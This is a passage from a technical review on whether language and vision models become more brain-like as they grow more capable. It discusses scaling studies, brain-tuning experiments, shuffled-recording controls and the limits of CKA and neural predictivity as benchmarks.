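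Shen and colleagues describe the relationship as one of diminishing returns, with similarity rising quickly at first and then more slowly as models improve. Their fitted curve implies the reverse. It is

$$\text{leaderboard score} = 73.43 + 19.06 \,\ln(\text{similarity})$$

By this formula, a model that goes from 10 to 20 points gains about 0.025 in similarity, and one that goes from 30 to 40 gains about 0.07. The curve fits only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 80% of the variance against 78%, so it is weak evidence either way. Still, these data show no sign that similarity levels off among the better models.

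### Does similarity come before ability?

Shen and colleagues also followed models through training. In the Pythia language models, whose developers published copies saved at many stages, similarity to the brain began to rise after about 1% of training and was stable by about 10%. Performance on two tests, guessing the last word of a passage and everyday physical reasoning, did not reach half of its eventual maximum until after the 10% mark. In a family of vision networks, similarity reached about 85% of its maximum within the first 20% of training. Shen and colleagues suggested that brain-like representations "may be a necessary stepping stone" to higher ability.

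Similarity to the brain could rise before reasoning ability without contributing to it. Spelling, common word order and many other things also improve before a model succeeds on a reasoning test. The tests are also scored only as right or wrong, so they can hide gradual progress until a model is good enough to choose correctly. To show that ability depends on similarity, researchers would have to keep similarity low during training and see whether ability still appeared.

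The version published in 2026, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, adds Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one time series improve forecasts of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Past similarity predicted later performance more reliably than past performance predicted later similarity. The abstract is now more cautious, calling brain-like representations an "early-emerging correlate of learning". A Granger test cannot exclude a third factor, perhaps basic command of language, that raises similarity early and performance late.

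The training curves also weaken the idea that similarity grows with ability. After the first tenth of training, the Pythia models kept improving on both tests, but their overall similarity stayed about the same, and similarity in the middle layers fell slightly.

### Eight models at 34 stages of training

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied the same Pythia family in more detail and with different methods. They tested eight models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 stages of training on about 300 billion tokens. They scored each against five sets of brain recordings of people reading or listening to language, using fitted maps tested on whole topics or stories held out from the fitting.

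To keep wide models from having an advantage, they used the same number of units from each model. Following the method neuroscientists use to find the language network, they gave every model sentences and lists of non-words, then kept the 128 units that responded most selectively to the sentences. Only those units went into the fitted map.

Until a model had processed about 128 million tokens, its brain score stayed close to that of an untrained model. The score then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the total, and flattened or declined for the rest of training. Small and large models followed much the same pattern. AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models with the primary visual cortex, which processes how the words look. That score hardly changed during training, so the rise in the score for the language network was not a general effect of training.

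They repeated the test on SmolLM2, a newer model with 360 million parameters whose developers published copies saved after 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens of training. Over that sixteenfold increase, the average brain score varied between 0.47 and 0.54 with no clear trend.

A flat score may only mean that the models have reached the noise ceiling, as on Pereira2018, where SmolLM2 scored between 0.96 and 1.14. But SmolLM2 reached roughly half of the ceiling on Tuckute2024, at most about a quarter on Blank2014, and no more than 0.05 on Narratives, a set of spoken stories. On those three recordings, the models stopped becoming more brain-like by this measure while much of the predictable signal was still unexplained.

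#### Grammar and reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues then asked which abilities develop on the same schedule as brain similarity. They distinguish formal competence, the command of a language's rules, from functional competence, the use of language to reason, draw on knowledge and act in the world. They measured formal competence with tests such as BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 nearly identical pairs. They measured functional competence with six sets of questions on science, social situations, physical common sense and similar topics.

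Formal competence rose early and levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, much as brain similarity did. Functional competence came later and was still growing when training ended. Across the stages of training, scores on the formal tests predicted brain scores significantly better than scores on the functional tests did. Untrained models fit the same pattern. They had some brain similarity and scored somewhat above chance on the formal tests, but did no better than guessing on the functional ones.

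The match in timing does not prove that grammar causes the similarity, because any skill that a model learns in the first few billion tokens, such as knowing which words tend to occur together, would produce a similar curve. The result is stronger evidence that functional competence does not increase the similarity, because a model that kept learning facts and inference for another 290 billion tokens did not become more similar to the language network.

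Brain scores also stopped rising with next-word prediction. During the first 2 billion tokens of training, models that predicted text better had higher brain scores, but this correlation then faded even though prediction kept improving. The same happened with the Futrell2018 reading times. Early in training, the words that models predicted poorly were increasingly the ones that slowed readers down. Later, the correlation between this match with human reading and brain similarity weakened, and in the larger models it became negative.

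AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the change to language models becoming better than people at predicting the next token, partly by using statistical patterns that readers don't notice. A model may therefore assign a high probability to a word that makes a person pause. This would also explain why the most accurate of Caucheteux and King's networks had lower brain scores than slightly less accurate ones. The models' advantage suggests that the human way of predicting the next word is not the best one.

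#### Size, with the number of features fixed

Across the fully trained Pythia models, size did not reliably predict brain similarity once every model contributed 128 units. The average score declined from 1 billion parameters to 6.9 billion. When the researchers tried 1,024 and 4,096 units, the scores rose slightly, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. This check matters because 128 units could be too few to represent a large model, which could spread its knowledge of language over many more.

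The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same width and design, and counted only what the trained model added. By this measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Together with AlKhamissi and colleagues' result, this makes it likely that part of the growth with size in earlier studies came from width. The main evidence that width doesn't explain all of that growth is the electrode study's result with compressed activations.

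### A child's worth of text

Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues asked in 2024 how much text a model needs before it matches the brain. They trained copies of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words and compared them with fMRI responses to sentences. The copy trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age ten, already came close to the highest score, and training on 1 billion words added little.

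This fits the early plateau in Pythia, but the amounts of training text differ. At 128 million tokens, or roughly 100 million words, the Pythia models still looked untrained. The training schedule probably explains this. Pythia processes about two million tokens between weight updates, so 128 million tokens amount to only about 60 updates. A network trained on a small collection of text normally goes over it many times. AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that the earlier study used only two models, four stages of training and one data set, Pereira2018.

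The finding removes one objection to using language models as models of people, namely that they need far more text than any person gets. It also limits how much a brain score can show about a model's capability, because GPT-2 after 100 million words is very weak by current standards, yet it scored almost as high on these recordings as a copy with ten times the training.

### Vision networks

In vision research, accuracy and brain similarity rose together for some years. An early Brain-Score study found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and how well they predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, although the link was weaker among the best networks. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the link had since reversed. On three sets of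 IT recordings on the Brain-Score platform, the more accurate recent networks predicted the neurons' responses less well.

They confirmed this with 135 networks and recordings from two other monkeys. The researchers showed each monkey 14 photographs many times, in different positions relative to its gaze, to find which part of a photograph excited each neuron. The neurons responded to faces, objects and things that usually go with faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons often responded to the background instead. Training on more images, training without labels and making networks resistant to adversarial attacks did not remove the trade-off.

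Backgrounds help a network classify ImageNet photographs, since a photograph full of water probably shows a fish or a boat. A network can therefore become more accurate by relying on clues that the monkey's neurons ignore. To test this explanation, Linsley and colleagues used a training method called the neural harmonizer. Volunteers had marked the parts of about 200,000 images that mattered for recognising the object, and the harmonizer penalises a network whenever the parts that drive its answer differ from the marked ones. Six networks trained this way predicted IT better than any of the others without losing accuracy, though they still explained only 50–60% of the variance.

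The experiment suggests that a model can be both highly accurate and similar to the brain, but that pursuing accuracy alone will not produce that similarity. Its main weakness is that the recordings come from neurons chosen because they respond to faces, and ImageNet has no face category. The reversal on the platform's ordinary object recordings makes this less of a concern.

The networks in that comparison differed in design, training images and much else. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, removed many of these differences by training over 600 networks themselves, varying the number of parameters and images systematically. They compared the networks with neurons in four areas of the monkey visual system, and with primates' patterns of mistakes in recognising objects. The average scores followed two curves:

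$$S_{\text{neurons}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

*C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations. As *C* grows, the second term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the match to neurons approaches 0.48 and the match to behaviour approaches 1.

| Operations used in training | Match to neurons | Match to behaviour |
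|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.45 | 0.54 |

These values come from the formulas. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, and the last row is probably beyond those scales. Training without labels gave the same pattern. Networks with different designs started at very different levels of similarity and ended at about the same level, as the convergence view would predict, but that level was less than half of the ceiling.

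In this study, the networks' mistakes became more human-like while their internal activity got no closer to the brain's. A developer who wants AI that acts like people could therefore measure its behaviour directly.

A follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), extended the test to eight data sets, including fMRI, EEG and MEG recordings from people. Similarity again rose and then flattened in every kind of recording. More accurate networks matched the brain better on average, but the gains shrank among the most accurate. The number of brain responses available for fitting the map had the largest effect on the scores. For several of the human data sets, the paper's curves suggest that scores would keep rising towards the ceiling with enough recordings. The height of a plateau therefore depends on the brain data as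 well as on the networks.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Recordings | Measure | Result as models grow or improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* | Language, 125 million to 175 billion parameters | fMRI, spoken stories | Fitted map, whole cortex | Rises up to about 30 billion |
| Hong and colleagues | Language, 82 million to 70 billion | Electrodes, a spoken story | Fitted map | Rises, then flattens or falls |
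| Shen and colleagues | Language, 0.5 to 72 billion | fMRI, photographs | CKA, best 5% of regions | Rises across models, flat after early training |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Language, 14 million to 6.9 billion | fMRI and electrodes, language network | Fitted map, 128 units | Flat after early training, no reliable effect of size |
| Linsley and colleagues | 135 vision networks | Monkey IT neurons | Fitted map | Falls |
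| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600 vision networks | Monkey neurons, four areas | Fitted map | Flattens |

The sharpest conflict is between the correlation of 0.89 in the 630-model study and the flat curves that AlKhamissi and colleagues found. The measure is one possible reason, because CKA gave real sentences and random strings similar scores in AlKhamissi and colleagues' checks. If CKA behaved the same way on the photograph data, some of the similarity between language models and brains would have nothing to do with what the captions meant. The photograph data may not have this problem, because they include nearly 25,000 images per person, while AlKhamissi and colleagues' language data sets contain at most about a thousand sentences, and more data should make any measure steadier. Feeding the 36 language models scrambled captions would test this.

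Gokce and colleagues included the same photograph recordings in their follow-up but scored them with fitted maps instead of CKA. Similarity still rose with accuracy before levelling off. This is only a partial check, but it makes it unlikely that the positive correlation for vision networks comes from CKA alone. Nobody has done the same for the 36 language models.

The recordings also differ in which model abilities they test. People in the 630-model study saw photographs and read nothing, so a language model could match their brain activity only if its representations of the captions were related to one another in the same way as the brain's responses to the photographs. The published abstract calls the result "visual-semantic alignment". A better model may do well on this test because it represents in more detail what a giraffe on a path looks like, even if it doesn't process sentences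 any more like people do. Grammar matters little in a one-line caption, but a model reading or hearing whole stories has to follow it throughout.

Shen and colleagues averaged each model's scores in the nine brain regions it matched best, and found the closest matches in areas involved in memory, emotion and combining information. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked only at the language network. Both could be right about the regions they examined. However, choosing the best regions separately for each model makes scores harder to compare, because two models' scores may come from different parts of the brain.

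The two studies also cover different ranges of capability. The largest Pythia model that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, from 2023, has 6.9 billion parameters, while the other study's 36 language models include much stronger ones with ten times as many. Similarity might rise again at levels of ability those Pythia models never reached. But both studies followed Pythia through training, and in both, similarity rose early and then stopped rising while ability kept growing. Similarity seems to keep rising in comparisons across finished models, which differ in size, width, training data and fine-tuning all at once.

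Networks that can barely use language or recognise objects resemble the brain less than competent ones do. Among competent networks, further gains in ability bring small increases in similarity, none, or a decrease, depending on the measure. If the brain's solution were also the best one for a machine, the most capable systems should be becoming more like the brain. A plateau does not rule out such convergence, since brain recordings may be too coarse to show it at later stages, but the studies that control most carefully for network size and width give it no support.

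A plateau is a serious practical fault in a benchmark. SmolLM2's average brain score was 0.50 after 250 billion tokens and 0.54 after 4 trillion, so a developer could hardly tell from the score whether the extra training had been worthwhile. None of these studies includes the strongest current systems, because scoring a model requires access to its activations, which the leading companies do not release.

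### What the language network can stand for

The brain's language network is a good standard for judging how a system processes words and sentences. A model that matches it well has probably learned much of what people use to understand a sentence.

The language network is a poor standard for general intelligence, because people do most of their reasoning elsewhere in the brain. Hard problems engage the multiple-demand network, and thinking about other minds engages another set of regions. When a language model improves at mathematics, there is no reason to expect its similarity to the language network to change. The plateau that AlKhamissi and colleagues found could therefore occur whether a model's reasoning is growing more like human reasoning, in ways that the language network doesn't reflect, or less like it.

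AlKhamissi and colleagues expect similarity to the multiple-demand network to follow functional competence more closely than formal competence. They did not test this, because the public recordings come from people reading ordinary sentences, which do not reliably engage that network. The network's responses to the same sentence also vary so much between people that they leave little for a model to predict. The 630-model study covers the whole cortex but has a similar limit, since its volunteers only looked at photographs.

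Experiments that engage the multiple-demand network usually alternate blocks of hard and easy problems and record one average response to each kind. Fitting a map from a model's activations to brain responses requires a separate response to each of hundreds of problems. Until someone collects such recordings, researchers cannot tell whether models become more brain-like as they get better at reasoning, the ability that has improved most in recent systems.

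## Does training on brain recordings make a model better?

Finished models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show whether brain similarity is useful. A more direct test is to change how well one model matches brain recordings and see what else changes. Most researchers who have tried this use brain-tuning, in which they train an existing model further so that its activity better predicts the recordings. They then test it on ordinary tasks.

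Any extra training changes a model, so the choice of comparison matters. Lewis and colleagues showed that even recordings unrelated to a task can bring a small gain. Experiments therefore need a control trained on shuffled recordings. It also helps to test whether data that is easier to collect, such as the activations of a larger network, would work as well.

### Early experiments

*Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) trained BERT to predict fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models* (Negi, Oota and Deniz, 2025) reports that the training improved BERT's predictions of brain activity without harming its performance on language tests.

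Vision researchers found a benefit earlier. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects while also matching recordings from six macaques. Networks that matched the recordings better were harder to fool with adversarial attacks and made more human-like mistakes. The gains did not extend to kinds of object missing from the training set. Donoso, whose own two methods remain untested, cites other gains from neural data in image recognition and robot control.

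### Speech models

For language, the clearest gains come from models that take in sound. Earlier work had found that these models match the brain's language regions mostly because of how words sound, and only slightly because of what they mean, so training on brain recordings could add information about meaning. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) tested this on Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper (the part that turns sound into activations), each with about 90 million parameters.

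The recordings came from eight people, who each listened to 6.4 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers kept the 30,000 to 50,000 least noisy voxels per person and added a layer that predicted the responses of those voxels from the model's activations. Separately for each person, they then trained most of the model to reduce the squared error of the predictions. They held out one story for testing.

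On that story, the brain-tuned versions of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT predicted responses in the language regions about 30% better than the originals did. Whisper did not improve significantly. To measure how much of each score depended on sound alone, the researchers predicted the model's activations from simple features, such as pairs of neighbouring speech sounds, and subtracted the prediction. If removing a feature this way lowered the brain score from 0.40 to 0.30 (invented figures), that feature accounted for 25% of the score. In the language regions, brain-tuning reduced the share that these features accounted for in all three models.

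The researchers then tried six tasks, including transcribing speech, recognising single words and working out what action a spoken request calls for. Brain-tuned models did better than the originals on every task except recognising the speaker's emotion. The study also had unusually thorough controls:

- Models tuned on recordings from the wrong stretches of the stories generally did worse on the tasks than the originals, and predicted the brain much less well.
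- Wav2vec 2.0 hardly changed when it trained further on the sound of the stories alone.
- Activations from a larger Whisper model, with 800 million parameters, helped less than the recordings on most tasks.
- Activations from the text model Llama 2 helped Wav2vec 2.0 slightly *more* than the recordings did, on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most.

The first two controls are good evidence that the recordings contained something useful. The last one suggests that, on some tasks, a developer could get the same benefit from a text model without scanning anyone. The researchers think this supports their view, because it suggests that both kinds of training improve the model's grasp of meaning. But one of those two tasks is an odd test of meaning. The model has to identify which of three sets of sentences in a speech collection a recording belongs to, and the makers of the collection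 designed the sets partly for their coverage of speech sounds and dialects.

Whisper's large gains in task scores are puzzling because its match to the language regions did not rise significantly. The original encoder often did little better than always guessing the most common answer, so it had the most room to improve. Moussa and colleagues also averaged most task scores over all of a model's layers, so a higher score does not guarantee that the best layer improved.

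The gains were smaller for larger models and with fewer recordings. Tuning still brought HuBERT close to a pretrained version with 320 million parameters, both on the tasks and in brain similarity. Recordings may therefore partly substitute for size in small speech models, but this trend gives no reason to expect much benefit for the largest ones.

Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, used more data per person, about 18 to 20 hours from each of three people. They trained the speech model WavLM with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights (here 68 million) and trains a small number of added ones (here 166,000). They trained it to increase the correlation, at each moment, between the predicted and recorded patterns of activity across the cortex.

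Predictions of brain activity improved by 12.5% on average. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to predict the activations of LLaMA, a text model, on transcripts of the stories. This tuning used no brain data, but it improved predictions of brain activity by 11.1%.

The small advantage of the recordings may also be specific to the person. When the researchers tested a brain-tuned model on the other two people, the average gain was between 7.7% and 10.6%, depending on whose recordings they had used for training, compared with 11.1% from LLaMA. With three people, the differences are too small to rank the two methods, but the recordings did not clearly improve predictions of brain activity more than LLaMA, a substitute that requires no recordings.

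The loss also gave more weight to regions with more voxels. Tuning on the whole cortex made predictions slightly worse in the auditory cortex, which is small, and tuning on the auditory cortex alone improved them there. Vattikonda and colleagues tested the models' knowledge only with linear probes, which are simple maps fitted from activations to a known property such as a word's GloVe vector. The final layers of the brain-tuned and LLaMA-tuned models held about the same amount of information about word meaning. The study included no practical tasks and no shuffled control.

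### Text models and bilingual readers

Text models already represent word meaning well, so recordings have less to add. Negi and colleagues looked for a benefit across languages. Six people fluent in Chinese and English read 11 stories in each language in a scanner. The researchers used seven of the stories to tune an English BERT and a Chinese BERT, each on the recordings for its own language. They used a contrastive loss, which is lower when a predicted response is closer to the right recording than to the others in the batch.

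They then ran both models on GLUE and its Chinese counterpart, CLUE, and reported improvement on most tasks, even in the language a model had not trained on. However, they counted ties as improvements, and the published scores in the table show less improvement than they reported.

| Model | Tests | Rose | Tied | Fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | English, 10 tasks | 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.56 |
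| Chinese BERT | Chinese, 7 tasks | 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.13 |
| Chinese BERT | English, 10 tasks | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.0 |
| English BERT | Chinese, 7 tasks | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.34 |

Changes this small are hard to tell from chance, since two training runs of the same BERT model can easily differ by a point on a small test. All four models, tuned or not, scored exactly 10.66 on one Chinese task, which suggests that none of them learned it. The study reported no shuffled control.

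A fuller version, *Brain-informed Fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), added models that had trained on several languages from the start. These improved on eight of nine English tasks and all seven Chinese tasks when tested in the language of the recordings. Training on recordings from bilingual readers also gave better results than training on recordings from monolingual readers on six of seven tasks. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from bilingual brains in particular. The comparison is a useful control, but the counts don't show whether any gain was large enough to matter.

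Not every attempt has worked. *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs* reports inconclusive results from an effort to improve language models' moral judgement with fMRI data.

### Training a model to predict the brain badly

All of these experiments were designed to raise brain similarity. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva also lowered it. If brain similarity matters for language, a model that loses it should become worse at language, even if it still predicts words well.

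The researchers used BERT, GPT-2 small and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. One set of fMRI recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book, with 1,211 brain images per person. The other came from six people reading podcast stories, with 4,028 images per person. Each model got two output layers, or heads. One predicted words as usual, and the other was a linear map that predicted the fMRI responses from the model's activations.

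In ordinary training, a program works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight to reduce the loss, and passes it back from the heads into the model. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the brain head's gradient where it enters the model. The head keeps learning to predict the recordings as well as it can, while the model's own weights change to make that harder. With *φ* for the head's weights, *θ* for the model's and *η* for the size of each step, an update is

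$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \eta\, w_b \frac{\partial L_{\text{brain}}}{\partial \varphi} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( w_t \frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial \theta} - w_b \frac{\partial L_{\text{brain}}}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

The second minus sign inside the bracket reverses the brain loss. Merlin and Toneva set the text weight *w*<sub>t</sub> to 0.1 and the brain weight *w*<sub>b</sub> to 10. Their brain loss was the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses. A correlation of −0.3 is as informative as one of +0.3, because the head could flip the sign of its predictions. With the square, the model can lower this part of the loss only by pushing the correlation towards zero.

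The control model went through the same procedure, including the reversal, but with the brain images in a random order, so it had no real connection between text and brain to lose. For a comparison, Merlin and Toneva required the misaligned model to match the brain less well with its word prediction intact. The misaligned BERT met this condition on the Harry Potter chapter for six of the eight readers.

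#### Win rates

The researchers then tested both models on Holmes, a benchmark of more than 200 data sets on grammar, meaning, word forms, simple reasoning and how sentences fit together. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its activations to answer questions such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. They repeated this six times per data set with different random starting points, and counted a win only when one model was significantly better in a statistical test.

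The researchers made four versions of each model for every reader, holding out a different quarter of the text for each version. If the control won on a data set in three of the four versions and the misaligned model won in none, their win scores were 0.75 and 0. A model's win rate is the average of its win scores.

A win rate measures how often one model beats another, not by how much. The six repetitions differ only in the classifier's starting point and the order of its data, so the test can detect a tiny difference between two particular networks. A model that was consistently 0.3 points better could win almost every comparison.

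| Model and recordings | Misaligned model worse than control | Brain-tuned model better than control | Brain-tuned model better than original |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Yes | Yes | Not significantly |
| BERT, podcast stories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Nearly (p = 0.055) | Yes | Not significantly |
| GPT-2, podcast stories | No consistent result | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, Harry Potter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
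| Llama, podcast stories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The misaligned models did worse overall, most noticeably in grammar and meaning. In the one case with no consistent result, the reversal had worked poorly, lowering the match significantly for only three of the six readers. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs similarity to the brain to keep its command of language.

Their design supports a causal claim, because the misaligned model and its control differed only in whether the recordings matched the text. But the cause may be less interesting than the paper suggests. Recordings of people reading reflect many ordinary features of text, such as which words appeared and, in the podcast data, how fast they came. To stop the brain head from using those features, training has to remove them from the model's activations or scramble them, and the model will then do worse on any test that needs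 them. Holmes includes tests of which words a sentence contains and how long it is. The result therefore shows that language models need some of the information that also drives the brain, which few people would doubt, but not that they need to organise it as the brain does.

The control also used the same procedure but probably did less damage to the model. Shuffled recordings give the brain head no consistent pattern to learn, so the reversed gradient is mostly noise. Real recordings push the model repeatedly in the same direction, and probably moved it further from where it started. A stricter control would have removed information that was just as easy to learn but did not come from a brain, such as the activations of another network. Merlin and Toneva also measured word prediction only on held-out parts of the texts that people had read in the scanner, so they could have missed a loss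 of ability on other kinds of text.

#### The brain-tuned models

For the opposite test, Merlin and Toneva trained brain-tuned models, which beat the control in all six settings. This comparison is much less careful. Besides having recordings that matched the text, the brain-tuned models trained without gradient reversal, and their loss used the plain correlation instead of its square. If the reversal harmed the control, the brain-tuned models could have beaten it without learning anything from the brain recordings.

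The comparison with the original models avoids that problem, and there the brain-tuned models were significantly better in only four of the six settings. All three models improved significantly on the podcast stories, but only Llama did on the Harry Potter chapter. The podcast data had more than three times as many images per reader, which fits Moussa and colleagues' finding that gains grow with the amount of data. But the podcast data also had more text, and the brain-tuned models trained on that text as well as on the recordings. The original models trained on neither, so some of the gain could come from the text.

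### Pulling a model towards the brain's arrangement of sentences

The missing control is a model that trains towards shuffled recordings without any reversal. Saman Rahbar, an independent researcher, included one in *The Score Is Not the Structure*. He trained Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the 627 sentences of Pereira2018, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \,(1 - \text{CKA})$$

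with λ set to 1. CKA here compares how the model's sixth layer and the brain arrange the same sentences, 16 at a time. To build the brain's side, Rahbar pooled the language-network voxels of all the readers and compressed them to 128 numbers per sentence, keeping the strongest patterns of variation. After training he measured CKA on all 627 sentences and tested grammar with BLiMP. The smallest model, over 20 training runs per condition, gave these averages:

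| Training target | CKA with the real recordings | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.095 | 74.1% |
| Text and real recordings | 0.337 | 74.5% |
| Text and shuffled recordings | 0.31 | 74.2% |
| Text and random numbers | 0.31 | 73.6% |

The ceiling, or best possible score, was about 0.54. Training on real recordings brought the model to 62% of the ceiling, but training on shuffled recordings brought it to 57%, a comparison that would be missing from a paper that reported only the first two rows. Real recordings raised CKA by 0.242, which was 0.028 more than shuffled ones did, so about an eighth of the rise was specific to the brain. For the two larger models, the brain-specific part was 0.068 and 0.064. These differences are small but reliable, so the models did learn something from the real recordings.

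#### Why shuffled recordings score 0.204

Rahbar also compared the real recordings with a shuffled copy of themselves, with no model involved. The two have nothing in common sentence by sentence, but their CKA was 0.204. He repeated this after compressing the recordings to different numbers of components, *k*, and found that the score was always close to *k* divided by the number of sentences, *n*:

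$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{128}{627} = 0.204$$

The measured score was 0.051 with 32 components, 0.102 with 64, and 0.409 with 256. Each component is a list of 627 numbers, one per sentence, so it defines a direction in a 627-dimensional space. Two unrelated sets of 128 directions overlap by chance, on average by 128 × 128 / 627, the equivalent of about 26 directions, or 20.4% of 128.

Rahbar presents *k*/*n* as a regularity he measured, and does not claim to have proved it. A short calculation gives the same result under one condition. If *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>k</sub> are the variances of the components, the CKA between an arrangement and its shuffled copy is on average about

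$$\frac{(v_1 + \dots + v_k)^2}{n\,(v_1^2 + \dots + v_k^2)}$$

This reduces to *k*/*n* when all the variances are equal, and is lower when a few components dominate. A researcher can therefore calculate the CKA expected by chance before training any model, and should do so whenever the recordings have many components and there are few sentences.

The baseline applies to two targets built in the same way, and isn't a floor for models. The text-only model scored 0.095, well below it. The same calculation suggests why training on shuffled recordings could raise that score so much. A model whose activations spread the sentences evenly over *d* directions, with no relation to the brain at all, would have a CKA of about

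$$\frac{\sqrt{d\,k}}{n}$$

With *k* at 128, a model that used 28 directions would score 0.095, and one that used 295 would score 0.31. Training towards any target with 128 equal components rewards a model for spreading sentences out more evenly, which could account for the whole rise even if the target contained no information about the brain. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Rahbar does not report how evenly the activations were spread.

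#### No detectable gain in grammar

The model trained on real recordings scored 0.4 points higher on BLiMP, which is well within the variation between runs (p = 0.36). Rahbar's statistical bounds put the true effect for the smallest model between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 1.4. Raising λ to 10 increased CKA to 0.38 but did not improve accuracy, which was 73.8%. At 1.4 billion parameters, both models trained on meaningless targets scored slightly higher than the one trained on brain recordings.

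The original 160-million-parameter model scored 76.9% before any of this training. Six passes through 627 sentences made every version worse at grammar, by three to six points depending on size. The training regime was therefore poorly suited to finding small benefits, but the decline occurred in all four conditions, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

### Why the two studies disagree

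| | Merlin and Toneva's brain-tuned models | Rahbar's models |
|---|---|---|
| Brain loss | Correlation between recordings and the predictions of a linear map | 1 − CKA, with no map |
| Recordings | One reader at a time, 1,211 or 4,028 images | 627 sentences, pooled over readers |
| Control | Shuffled recordings plus gradient reversal | Shuffled recordings, otherwise identical |
| Test | Classifiers trained on the model's activations | Whether the model itself finds the grammatical sentence more probable |
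| Unit of success | Share of significant wins | Percentage points |

The difference in controls probably matters most. Rahbar compared models that differed only in their training target and detected no benefit. Merlin and Toneva found a consistent benefit over a control that had also been trained with gradient reversal, but a less consistent one over the original models. Training their brain-tuned models again on shuffled recordings, without the reversal, would show how much of their result depends on the brain.

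The tests also measure different things. A classifier can use information in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to predict words. Brain-tuning could therefore make grammatical features easier for a classifier to read without changing the model's preferences between sentences, and both studies would be right. The two results are also compatible in size, because Rahbar's bounds don't rule out a one-point gain, and a gain of that size on every data set could give a very high win rate.

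The loss may be another reason. With a fitted map, a model can lower the brain loss by changing a few patterns in its activations and keep the rest for language. CKA depends most on the strongest patterns, so raising it requires changing much of the layer, and most of that change apparently had nothing to do with the brain.

The two studies' data differ in amount and in kind. Rahbar averaged each sentence's activations over all its tokens and had one brain response per sentence, which loses most of what happens as a reader processes the grammar. He acknowledges that a target designed to preserve grammatical structure might behave differently. Merlin and Toneva used recordings taken every two seconds while people read a continuous text, and had two to six times as many responses per reader as Rahbar.

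### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A higher CKA with the brain might have been modest evidence that a model had learned something the brain also represents, but it is hardly evidence at all once the model has been trained on CKA. On a leaderboard that ranked models by Rahbar's CKA score, a model trained on random numbers would score three times as high as the text-only model.

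Testing on new sentences would not expose this problem without the shuffled control. The models trained on shuffled recordings never saw the correct pairing of sentences and responses, so they can't have memorised it, yet their scores rose.

Neural predictivity is harder to raise in this way. When Moussa and colleagues tuned speech models on recordings from the wrong parts of the stories, the models' scores on a new story fell below those of the originals. A linear map can already rescale or spread out a model's activations, so tuning the model to do the same gains little. To predict new responses better, the activations have to contain more information about what the person heard.

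That information need not come from a brain. Vattikonda and colleagues got most of their improvement from LLaMA's activations. The improvement was real, because the model did learn more about the meaning of speech, but a developer who saw only the higher brain score could not tell that it came from another language model. A wider layer or a better record of where each word comes in a passage can also raise neural predictivity, and training a model to raise that score will lead to such shortcuts if they are easier to learn than what the brain does.

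Developers can make this less likely by testing a tuned model on something it wasn't trained on. Vattikonda and colleagues tested theirs on other people's brains, though those people had heard the same stories in the same kind of scanner. Electrode recordings would be a stricter check on a model tuned with fMRI, because the model could not pass by learning the quirks of the blood response.

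## What the definition of AGI changes

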